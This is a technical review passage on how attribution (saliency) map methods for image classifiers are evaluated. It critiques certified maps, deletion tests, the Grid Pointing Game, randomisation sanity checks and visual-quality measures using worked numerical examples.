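The tail scores better on sufficiency because it is better evidence by itself. The muzzle matters more when everything else is present, so it scores better on comprehensiveness. This difference is not a measurement error, and insertion and deletion can disagree for the same reason.

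Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a measure must also specify which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's use should justify these choices, and take as an example the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit. They also describe an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues, which applied reliability tests from psychometrics to measures for image maps and found that the measures did not assess the same kind of fidelity.

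Incomplete requirements can't explain all the disagreement. Rong and colleagues kept the same two removal orders but filled in the removed pixels better, and agreement between the orders rose from about 0 to about 0.6. Much of the earlier disagreement was therefore probably an artefact of the filling-in. The rest may be genuine, because a method can be good at finding unimportant pixels but poor at ranking important ones.

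### What complete and linear methods cannot show

Some limits do not depend on the choice of test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from a feature's score how the output responds when that feature changes near the image. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Complete*: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output on the baseline.
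- *Linear*: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both. Of the twelve methods that Anani and colleagues certified, only Integrated Gradients fits the definition.

Suppose the user must decide between two ways the output might depend on a feature within a small interval, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of recognising the second. The theorem states that, for any rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method,

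specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. The theorem requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the interval and a model class rich enough to continue the local behaviour piecewise linearly. Neural networks with ReLU units easily meet the second condition.

One feature is enough to see why. Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), which depends on only two points. These functions all get a score of 1:

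- f(x) = x, which rises at 1;
- f(x) = 1.5x up to 0.8 and 2 − x after that, which falls at 1;
- f(x) = 2x up to 0.5 and 1 after that, which is flat at 1.

Conversely, a function that rises at 1 can get any score, because its value at 0 can be chosen freely. The general proof uses linearity to extend this construction to models with many features. The plain gradient does not have this problem if the question is about small enough changes. It is 1, −1 and 0 for the three functions.

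The theorem shows that users can't infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the output ignores the feature, though both readings are common. The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, so it doesn't show that Integrated Gradients gives the wrong answer for a particular trained network. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, which is true of the part of a ResNet after its last feature maps. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much narrower claim.

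Complete and linear methods also do poorly in average cases. For a family of simple one-variable polynomials, any such method gives a score with the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models. In experiments with trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but all five methods were near chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because each question concerned a single pixel, which has a tiny effect on the output, whereas people usually read maps for regions.

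Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by defining the question, changing the feature and running the network many times. For images this is close to a deletion test, so it has the same problem of choosing what to put in place of the pixels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models rank two strongly correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across the models, and decisive about every pair. The paper gives a four-line proof and a version checked by computer in the language Lean. The result does not limit the pixel certificate, because the certificate keeps the network fixed.

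### The certified deletion test

Anani and colleagues adapt the deletion test to certified maps. They compute the certified map of an image at several values of K. Starting with the smallest K, they zero out the pixels certified as important and record the network's confidence in the correct class after each step. A pixel in the top 5% is also in the top 10%, so each step adds pixels to those already deleted.

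At the input layer, LRP and RISE produced the steepest drop after the first step, and Grad-CAM the smallest. At the final layer, most methods changed the predicted label at the first step. Even Gradient and Guided Backpropagation caused steep drops there, though their maps localise no better than chance. Anani and colleagues suspect that the grid-like patterns of these maps disrupt the network without identifying relevant regions. They conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness.

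The faithfulness part of that conclusion is weak, because each method deletes a different number of pixels. With 96 votes required out of 100, a method can certify from none to about 2,600 pixels as important at K = 5. The published curves plot confidence against the deletion step, not the share of pixels removed. RISE and LRP had the highest certification rates at the input layer, so they probably deleted the most pixels. Grad-CAM abstained on almost the whole image in the input-layer grids, and if it did so on single images too, the test deleted almost none of their pixels.

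Suppose one method certifies 2,400 pixels and lowers confidence by 0.60, while another certifies 300 pixels and lowers it by 0.20. The first has the steeper curve, but the second lowers confidence by 0.067 per hundred certified pixels, compared with 0.025 for the first. The test as designed would count the second method's abstentions as a lack of faithfulness, although %certified already counts them as a lack of robustness.

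At the final layer, the test can't distinguish between the methods if nearly all of them flip the label at once. The suspicion about grid-like patterns applies to any method, since each may delete pixels in a pattern that confuses the network. The figure has no control that deletes the same number of pixels at random, so we can't tell how much of any drop comes from the choice of pixels. Setting deleted pixels to zero is also the kind of filling-in that caused trouble in the older tests, and it again favours RISE.

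The reported curves also cover only ResNet-18. The ranking of the methods may not hold for the study's other four networks, since on FunnyBirds the ranking depended on the network.

A fairer test would delete the same number of pixels for every method. The user can rank the pixels by their votes, meaning the share of noisy copies on which each pixel was important, then delete the first 500, 1,000 and 2,500. To test the certified sets themselves, the user needs a control of the same size and shape for each set, such as the same method's mask for another image. The result is then the difference between the drop from deleting the set and the drop from deleting the control. Scattered random pixels would be a poor control for a smooth map, because a network may respond differently to scattered black dots than to one black patch.

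All methods should also be compared on the same images, at the same map resolution and with deleted pixels filled in the same way. Repeating the test with Rong and colleagues' noisy averages instead of black pixels would show whether the ranking depends on the black filling. To test certification itself, the user could, for each method, delete the certified pixels from one copy of the image and the same number of top pixels of the ordinary map from another. A larger drop in confidence from deleting the certified pixels would mean that certification has selected better evidence, while equal drops would mean that it has made the map more stable but no more faithful.

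## Measuring localisation

Localisation tests compare the attribution map with the region where the evidence should be, usually the object that the label names. Unlike faithfulness tests, which alter the image and record how the output changes, they leave the image unchanged. In the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the region. An energy-based version measures the share of total attribution that falls there.

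These scores mean little without a baseline. A random point would score a hit 61% of the time with the boxes that *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses around ImageNet objects. Ties can also distort the result. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that the software library Quantus counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest score lies inside the region. This favours methods such as LIME that give every pixel in a patch the same score. These methods lose most of their advantage when the test picks one of the tied pixels at random.

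### When the object is the right answer

A map that marks the object is correct only if the network relied on the object. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) gives the example of X-rays in which every tumour image also has a small cross at the bottom. A network can learn to rely on the cross, and a faithful map then marks the cross and misses the tumour. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes the opposite error, where a map marks the object although the network used the background.

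Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in MRI scans, with and without an extra objective that keeps Grad-CAM maps consistent under flips and crops. The objective raised the pointing-game score from 27% to 36% and the share of attribution inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. Faithfulness showed no such gain. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 and a third measure stayed at 0.57. The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between the five test groups, so they don't show that faithfulness fell either.

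The networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumour scans correctly, but Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on the tumour in fewer than 13%. Those maps may still be correct, because earlier work showed that other parts of the scans in this dataset also reveal the tumour type.

The location of an attribution can be used to judge whether it is correct if the background can't help the network classify the image. Domeniconi and colleagues built such a dataset by placing six kinds of geometric shape on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class has the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks still reach about 99% accuracy, so they must be using the shapes. Any attribution on the background is therefore an error. But the ground truth is the whole shape, and a network might tell a triangle from a square by one corner, in which case a faithful map would get a low score for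 highlighting only that corner.

### The Grid Pointing Game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, applied a similar idea to photographs. In the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), they join n × n images of different classes into one picture and compute a map for one of the classes. The other images should contain no evidence for that class, so all the positive attribution should fall in one cell. The score of cell i is

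Lᵢ = (positive attribution in cell i) / (positive attribution in the whole grid).

A perfect map scores 1. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 1/n², or 0.25 for a two-by-two grid. Suppose each cell has only four pixels, and the map for the class in the top left looks like this:

| Cell | Scores of its four pixels | Positive attribution |
|---|---|---|
| top left (target) | 9, 6, 4, 1 | 20 |
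| top right | 3, 2, −1, −2 | 5 |
| bottom left | 2.5, 0.5, −1, −3 | 3 |
| bottom right | 1.5, 0.5, −2, −4 | 2 |

The GridPG score is 20/30 = 0.67. The test needs no hand-drawn regions, and attribution anywhere in the cell counts as correct. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, attribution on the water counts, whereas a box around the boat would exclude most of that attribution.

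GridPG makes sense only for images the network classifies correctly when shown alone, so Böhle and colleagues chose those with the highest scores for their correct class. Anani and colleagues tested all five networks on images selected with ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and the other three may give some of these images lower scores for the correct class.

Even when the network classifies each image confidently, evidence for a class may come from outside that class's cell. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two dogs of different breeds. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of the second dog also affect the score for the first dog's breed, because the network averages local class scores over the whole picture. Suppose the local scores for the first breed add up to 12 in its own cell, 4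 in the other dog's cell and 0 in the remaining two. A faithful map then has a GridPG score of 12/16 = 0.75, and a map that scores 1 omits the evidence in the other dog's cell.

The objection is probably stronger for vision transformers, whose attention layers connect every patch with every other. Researchers still use GridPG for them, as in *DAVE* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for these networks.

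### Disconnecting the other images

Rao and colleagues changed the network so that the other images can't affect the output, which makes any attribution outside the target cell certainly wrong. In this setting, called DiFull, each of the four images passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. Two opposite corners hold images of the same class, to expose methods that mark everything resembling that class.

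In a milder setting, DiPart, the whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together and only the heads are separate, so pixels just across a border can still have some influence. The two settings gave similar results.

Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method in each setting, using VGG-11 and ResNet-18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven convolutional networks and added LRP.

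| Method | GridPG, input layer | GridPG, final layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | near chance | high, similar to Grad-CAM | almost perfect |
| LRP | high | high | almost perfect |
| Grad-CAM | poor | high | lower than on GridPG |
| Occlusion | lower than at the final layer | high | high |
| RISE, 1,000 masks | poor | poor | poor |

DiFull exposes a fault in Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses a single weight per feature map, so it can't distinguish between two images of the same class. If both have equally strong features, each gets half of the attribution and the score is 0.5, although one of them has no connection to the output. Layer-CAM avoids this error because it has a separate weight for each location.

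The gradient methods' almost perfect scores prove much less, because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero by construction. A gradient map would score 1 even if it were pure noise inside the target cell. For this reason, Rao and colleagues call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

LRP's high scores depend on its settings. With the γ-rule in the convolutional layers after the first, it localised poorly at the input layer for γ up to 0.01 but well for larger values. It also localised well with the z⁺-rule. GridPG ignores negative attribution, which favours rules that suppress negative contributions.

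Blurring a map can also raise its score. Rao and colleagues used a 257-pixel window to blur Integrated Gradients maps from the input layer of VGG-11, and the blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM's final-layer maps. A map blurred this much shows little more than which of the four images holds the evidence, but GridPG doesn't measure anything finer.

### Certified GridPG and its ceiling

Anani and colleagues count certified pixels instead of adding up attribution. The Certified GridPG score of cell i is

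cLᵢ = (pixels certified as important in cell i) / (pixels certified as important in the whole grid).

This change limits how high the score can go. The target cell has only 25% of the pixels in a two-by-two grid. At K = 50, a method that certifies its entire top half must mark at least as many pixels outside the cell as inside it, so its best possible score is 25/50 = 0.5. At K = 30 the limit is 25/30 = 0.83, and at K = 25 or less it is 1. If a method certifies a share a of the whole grid as important, its ceiling is

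min(1, 0.25/a).

Abstention raises the ceiling because it makes a smaller:

| K | All top pixels certified | 80% of them | 60% of them | 50% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the example with four pixels per cell, the top half of the pixels have attribution scores of 9, 6, 4 and 1 in the target cell and 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 outside it. If all eight pass certification, the localisation score is 4/8 = 0.5, the highest possible with eight certified pixels because the target cell has only four. If only the four highest-scoring pixels pass, the localisation score rises to 3/4 = 0.75, although the certified map covers only three of the target cell's four pixels. If only the pixel with a score of 9 passes, the localisation score is 1.

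Comparisons at K = 50 are therefore biased against stable methods. A method that certified the whole top half of a 448 by 448 grid and covered the target cell completely would score 0.5. Another that certified 1,000 pixels, 600 of them in the target cell, would score 0.6 while covering 1.2% of the cell. Dividing each score by its ceiling puts the first method ahead, at 1 against 0.6. But a method that certified a single correct pixel would also get 1, so a fair comparison must also report the share of the target cell covered.

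The ceiling also affects comparisons between values of K. The same perfectly stable map, with every pixel in the target cell ranked above all others, scores 0.5 at K = 50, 0.83 at K = 30 and 1 at K = 10. Anani and colleagues suggest that a smaller K sharpens the focus on the correct image. They argue that raising τ to 0.75 helps because the pixels that still pass are the most reliable ones. Both explanations may be partly right, but a rising ceiling could produce the same pattern.

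When a method certifies no pixel as important, the formula gives 0/0. This happened on some grids with Gradient and Guided Backpropagation at the final layer, and Anani and colleagues don't say what score they gave such grids.

### Results at the two layers

The table shows the main results for ResNet-18. The column for certified pixels refers to the input layer.

| Method | Certified GridPG, input layer | Pixels certified | Certified GridPG, final layer |
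|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | highest of the backpropagation methods at K = 50 | almost none | near chance |
| Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients | next highest | almost none | good |
| Guided Backpropagation | lowest of the backpropagation methods | almost none | near chance |
| LRP | near-perfect at K = 10 | many | good |
| RISE | near-perfect at K = 10 | most of all methods | good |
| Occlusion | near-perfect at K = 10 | few | good |
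| CAM, Grad-CAM | below chance | almost none | near-perfect at K = 10 |
| Other activation methods | below chance | almost none | good at the smallest radius, below chance at larger ones |

LRP scored lower at K = 50 than three methods that certified almost no pixels. The ceiling alone could explain this, since LRP certified far more pixels. The results at K = 10 are more informative because every method can reach a score of 1. A near-perfect score at this K means almost all the pixels certified as important lie in the correct image.

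Activation methods may have scored below chance at the input layer without preferring the wrong images. They abstained on almost the whole grid, so their scores could depend on a few stray pixels or on how grids with no important pixels were handled. Rao and colleagues also found median scores below 0.25 for most of these methods with ordinary GridPG. Even a map that ignores the class can produce such a median. If the four cells receive 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55 of its attribution, the scores for the four classes have a mean of 0.25 but a median of 0.175.

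At the final layer, Grad-CAM++, Layer-CAM and Ablation-CAM fell below chance as the radius increased. More noise leads to more abstention, which raises the ceiling, so the ceiling can't explain this drop. Either their stable pixels were in the wrong images, or empty grids lowered the scores.

Anani and colleagues compared all five networks at K = 30, where the ceiling is at least 0.83 and distorts the ranking less. RISE and LRP combined good localisation with many certified pixels at the input layer. On Wide ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, Gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients scored highest, but again had almost no certified pixels. On VGG-11, though, input-layer localisation was poor even for backpropagation and perturbation methods. On ViT-B/16, RISE did well at the final layer while most other methods failed. Anani and colleagues don't explain how ViT-B/16 handled grids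 twice as wide as its usual images.

### Certified and ordinary scores

For ResNet-18, Anani and colleagues also plotted each method's Certified GridPG against its ordinary GridPG. At the input layer, backpropagation and activation methods had higher certified scores than ordinary ones. Anani and colleagues suggest that certification rejects false evidence outside the target cell.

Averaging over noisy copies is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher score. Wang and Kong measured ordinary GridPG for Integrated Gradients on 5,000 ImageNet examples and got 0.402 without averaging and 0.411 with Gaussian noise. Selecting fewer pixels may be enough to raise the score. In the four-cell example, the top eight pixels score 0.5 and the top four score 0.75 without certification. A proper control would take as many top pixels from the ordinary map as the method certifies.

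At the final layer, most methods scored about the same on ordinary GridPG and Certified GridPG. Grad-CAM scored highest on both, and only RISE scored higher on the certified version than on the ordinary one. This gain may come from the formulas, because ordinary GridPG adds up attribution while Certified GridPG depends only on rank. If RISE uses class probabilities, its scores are never negative, even far from the target. If every pixel scores 0.3 in the target cell and 0.2 in the other three, ordinary GridPG is 0.3/(0.3 + 3 × 0.2) = 0.33, not far above chance. But the top 25% of pixels all lie in the target cell, so Certified GridPG can reach 1 at K = 25.

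This difference may also help explain why RISE did poorly in Rao and colleagues' tests but was among the best in the certified ones. The number of masks could matter too, since Rao and colleagues used 1,000 and Anani and colleagues used 6,000.

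## Judging visual quality

People usually call an attribution map good-looking if it is sharp, sparse and on the object. Localisation tests measure whether the map is on the object, and simple formulas measure sharpness and sparsity from the map alone.

A map is sparse if a few pixels hold most of the attribution. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, also measures this. For N pixels whose absolute scores, sorted from smallest to largest, are a₁ to a_N,

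G = Σₖ (2k − N − 1)·aₖ / (N·Σₖ aₖ).

The index is 0 if all scores are equal and 1 − 1/N if one of the N pixels has all the attribution. Four pixels with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 9 give (1 × 1 + 3 × 9)/(4 × 10) = 0.70, while scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3 give 0.10.

Sharpness is harder to measure. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) uses it to measure how noisy gradient maps are. If a map marks 2,500 pixels with 1 and the rest with 0, its total variation is 200 when the marked pixels form a solid square and 10,000 when none of them touch. The Gini index ignores position, so it is 0.95 in both cases. But fine detail raises total variation just as noise does, so a lower value isn't always better.

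Display choices also affect how a map looks. Levine and colleagues note that researchers nearly always rescale maps before showing them and often clip the highest scores. If one pixel scores 100 and the others at most 1, the unclipped picture is a dot on a black background. Clipping at 1 makes the rest of the map visible.

### Maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that some attribution maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. They therefore tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned.

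In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random values in stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original map. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared its maps on test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

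| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | almost no change | map changes but still marks most of the digit |
| Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline of the object remains |

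For Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but with absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation.

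This happens because each map is the product of the image and the gradient. Suppose half the pixels of an image are 0 and half are 1, and two unrelated networks give random gradients. Both maps are 0 wherever the image is 0, whatever the gradients are. The expected Spearman correlation between the maps is 0 for signed scores but 6/7, or about 0.86, for absolute scores.

Attribution maps from random networks can also show edges without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter followed by ReLUs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the gradient can change as well.

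### Disputes over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can determine the result of a sanity check. If a photograph contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and their maps should then look alike.

To avoid this, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation then marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for one with random weights. This shows that the method's maps can depend on the weights, though the evidence is example pictures rather than similarity scores. The method may still be insensitive to the weights on ordinary photographs, where people mostly use it.

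*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the way the new weights are drawn may also matter, although Adebayo and colleagues had obtained identical results with two different distributions.

A more serious problem is that the test rewards noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a common measure of similarity between images. For patches A and B, it contains the factor

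(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a small constant. For two patches of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that draws random dots therefore gets an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the weights.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should often stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make that surface affect the output. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations past the randomised weights. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

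Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a randomly weighted unit has two groups with the same number of inputs, and the values in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. If the large-valued group's total contribution is positive, the other group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

These arguments help explain why Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient methods on the randomisation test but better when Binder and colleagues replaced high-scoring regions with blurred copies. The blurring test has its own biases, so it doesn't prove the two methods are more faithful. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank methods. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the test necessary but not sufficient.

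Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version randomises the network from the input upwards and averages maps over 50 noisy copies before comparing them. This made the gradient methods look less sensitive to the weights, as expected if noise had helped them. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

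Their other version compares the complexity of the map before and after randomising the whole network. It sorts the scores into B bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative rise in ξ. On this test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above Gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. But entropy ignores position, so the result is 0 if all the attribution moves from a dog to the sky and the scores keep the same distribution. It is also 0 for every sparsified map, because a fixed share of pixels always gets 1.

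Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods they tested pass the pass-or-fail version, since every map changed to some degree. This version is very easy to pass, because random dots change too.

Researchers still use the original test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM but keeps the rank correlation of absolute scores, although noise can also lower that correlation.

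The choice of similarity measure can determine whether a map appears to change after randomisation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in maps of a vision transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomisation, which suggests almost no change. But the overlap of their top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. RISE maps also had a cosine near 1 despite a changed ranking. When all scores are positive and vary little around their mean, the shared mean dominates the cosine. For example, two unrelated maps with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine of about 0.96. Top-K overlap is more relevant for certified maps because they use only ranks.

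*FedXCrop* (2026) compares Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on 40 photographs, using a network that recognises crop diseases. The table gives the rank correlation with the original map.

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that its good localisation scores should be treated with caution. Binder and colleagues' argument weakens this conclusion, because the high correlations occur only while most of the network is intact. The two methods differ little when all weights are randomised.

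A method can also look worse than it is. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) resemble the output of an edge detector, but on 100 ImageNet images, the regions selected for the trained and the fully randomised network had an average intersection over union of only 4%.

### Certified maps in three tones

Anani and colleagues use colour for pixels certified as important, white for those certified as unimportant and grey for abstentions. An ordinary map has no equivalent of the grey, so a reader can't tell whether a pale pixel is reliably unimportant or would have ranked much higher after a tiny change to the image.

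On a photograph of a fish, LRP's certified map marks the eye at K = 5 and the whole fish at K = 50. Anani and colleagues find that input-layer methods benefit from a larger K, because noise makes their detailed rankings unstable. Activation methods benefit from a smaller K, which picks out finer parts of their coarse maps.

To show several levels at once, they lay the certified maps for K = 50, 25, 10 and 5 over one another. Each pixel takes the shade of the smallest K at which it is certified as important, and darker shades mean greater importance. The table gives hypothetical votes for four pixels, using the default requirement of 96 votes out of 100.

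| Pixel | In top 5% | In top 10% | In top 25% | In top 50% | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | K = 5, darkest |
| B | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 | K = 10 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 98 | K = 50, lightest |
| D | 0 | 30 | 70 | 99 | K = 50, lightest |

The shades give only a rough ranking. A and B get different shades although they differ by only two votes at K = 5, and A is not guaranteed to stay ahead of B within the radius. C and D get the same shade, although C is certified as outside the top 25% and D is in it on most copies. The user can see this difference only in the separate map for K = 25. An overlay also combines four certificates, each with an error rate of 0.1%, so the whole picture is guaranteed with 99.6% confidence rather than 99.9%.

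Certification can't show that the network used the marked pixels. If the map came from an edge detector, the strongest edges in a photograph would probably still be certified. Neighbouring black and white pixels differ by 1, and the default noise typically changes this difference by only about 0.21. In Anani and colleagues' grids, Guided Backpropagation at the input layer mainly highlights edges, whichever image is the target. They did not run a test with random weights, but a simple one would certify maps for the trained network and a randomised copy, then measure how many important pixels the two share.

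A clear picture does not prove that a map helps anyone. Anani and colleagues call their certified maps interpretable but did not test them on people. A suitable experiment would show one group of participants certified maps, a second group ordinary maps and a third only the photographs. All three groups would then predict the network's labels for new images or look for its errors.

### Choosing examples with AggAtt

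Researchers can make almost any method look good by choosing the right examples. Rao and colleagues therefore proposed AggAtt, short for aggregate attribution, which summarises the maps for a whole set of image grids:

1. Choose one position in the grid, such as the top left, and compute a map for the class there in every grid.
2. Sort the maps by their GridPG score, from best to worst.
3. Divide them into the ranges 0–2%, 2–5%, 5–50%, 50–95%, 95–98% and 98–100%.
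4. Average the maps in each range and show the six averages side by side.

The ranges are narrow at both ends because Rao and colleagues found that most methods performed consistently on most images but differed sharply in their best and worst cases. With 2,000 maps, the first and last averages each cover 40 maps, and the two middle ones each cover 900.

When Rao and colleagues disconnected the other images in the grid, AggAtt showed that RISE localised well on about half of the grids and gave noisy maps on the rest. With ordinary grids, the worst maps from Input × Gradient and Grad-CAM at the final layer often marked features in other images that resembled the target class. Such maps may still be correct, as in the grid with two dogs.

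AggAtt needs the correct region to be in the same place every time, so it works for grids but not for ordinary photographs. Averaging also removes fine detail, so an average of 900 maps can show that attribution falls in the top left, but not whether it follows the outline of a dog.

Anani and colleagues keep the sorting but show the certified map at the median position of each range instead of an average. This preserves the three tones and still prevents hand-picking. At the final layer, Occlusion's example from the best range is almost perfect. But with only 100 grids per method, the best and worst ranges contain two maps each. A map whose only certified pixel is in the correct image also ranks at the top.

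## Which design features account for the differences

Most of the twelve methods have almost no certified pixels at the input layer, and all of them have more at the final layer. The table compares their %certified, the share of pixels on which the certificate does not abstain. It ranks the methods without giving percentages because Anani and colleagues publish these results as bar charts without printed values.

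| Method | Input layer, ResNet-18 | Final layer, ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | highest at every radius | high | high at both layers |
| LRP | second highest | higher than at the input layer | not tested |
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation | near zero | highest, and steady as the radius grows | low at both layers |
| Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients | near zero | higher, but falls as the radius grows | low at both layers |
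| Occlusion | low | high | no separate comment |
| CAM, Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM | low | above Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP at larger radii | poor at the final layer (CAM not tested) |
| Grad-CAM++, Layer-CAM | low | highest of the activation methods | poor at the final layer |

On the other three convolutional networks, RISE and LRP again certify the most at the input layer, while Gradient and Guided Backpropagation again do so at the final layer.

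Anani and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness (%certified) and localisation (Certified GridPG), but their plots show little sign that a method must give up one to get the other. RISE does well on both measures at both layers, LRP does so at the input layer, and most methods improve on both at the final layer. Gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients look like exceptions at the input layer of the larger ResNets, where they localise well but certify almost nothing, so their localisation scores rest on very few pixels. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation also look like exceptions at the final layer, where they certify nearly everything but localise at chance level, for a reason unrelated to a trade-off.

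### A gradient that is the same everywhere

A ResNet averages each of its final feature maps over 49 locations and then applies one linear layer. The class score is

f = bias + Σₖ wₖ · (1/49) · Σᵤᵥ Aᵏᵤᵥ,

and its derivative with respect to one cell of one feature map is

∂f/∂Aᵏᵤᵥ = wₖ/49.

The gradient does not depend on the location (u, v) or on the feature values. For a given class, it is therefore the same in all 49 cells, for every image and every noisy copy. Summing it over the 512 feature maps gives one constant, c, at every location. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, observe the same in ResNet-50, where the averaging layer passes an identical gradient to each location.

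Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, and there are none between the final feature maps and the class score. It is therefore identical to Gradient at this layer, which explains why the two behave alike.

The derivation explains both the certification and the localisation results. Noise cannot change a map that does not depend on the image, so such a map passes certification at any radius. A uniform map also assigns equal attribution to the four quarters of an image grid, so its localisation score is at chance level.

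Deleting these methods' certified pixels made the network's confidence drop steeply. If every pixel had tied exactly, and the code counted ties as unimportant, there would have been no pixels to delete, so some pixels must have ranked above others on nearly every copy.

Rounding errors could produce such a ranking. When bilinear interpolation enlarges a constant map, each pixel's score is a weighted average of four values that all equal c. In exact arithmetic the average is also c, but rounding can shift it by about one part in ten million. The error depends only on c and on where the pixel lies between the cells, so it repeats every 32 pixels and is identical on every copy. That would create a fixed, grid-like pattern with the same density in each quarter. The published deletion test starts at K = 10, so its first step could cover the photograph with up to about 5,000 regularly spaced black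 pixels. This would fit Anani and colleagues' suspicion that the pattern itself disrupts the network. The rounding explanation is only a conjecture, but the constant gradient follows from the architecture.

Anani and colleagues attribute the nearly constant maps to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. This can't be the reason in ResNet-18, because its only max-pooling layer is near the input, outside the part of the network that a final-layer map explains.

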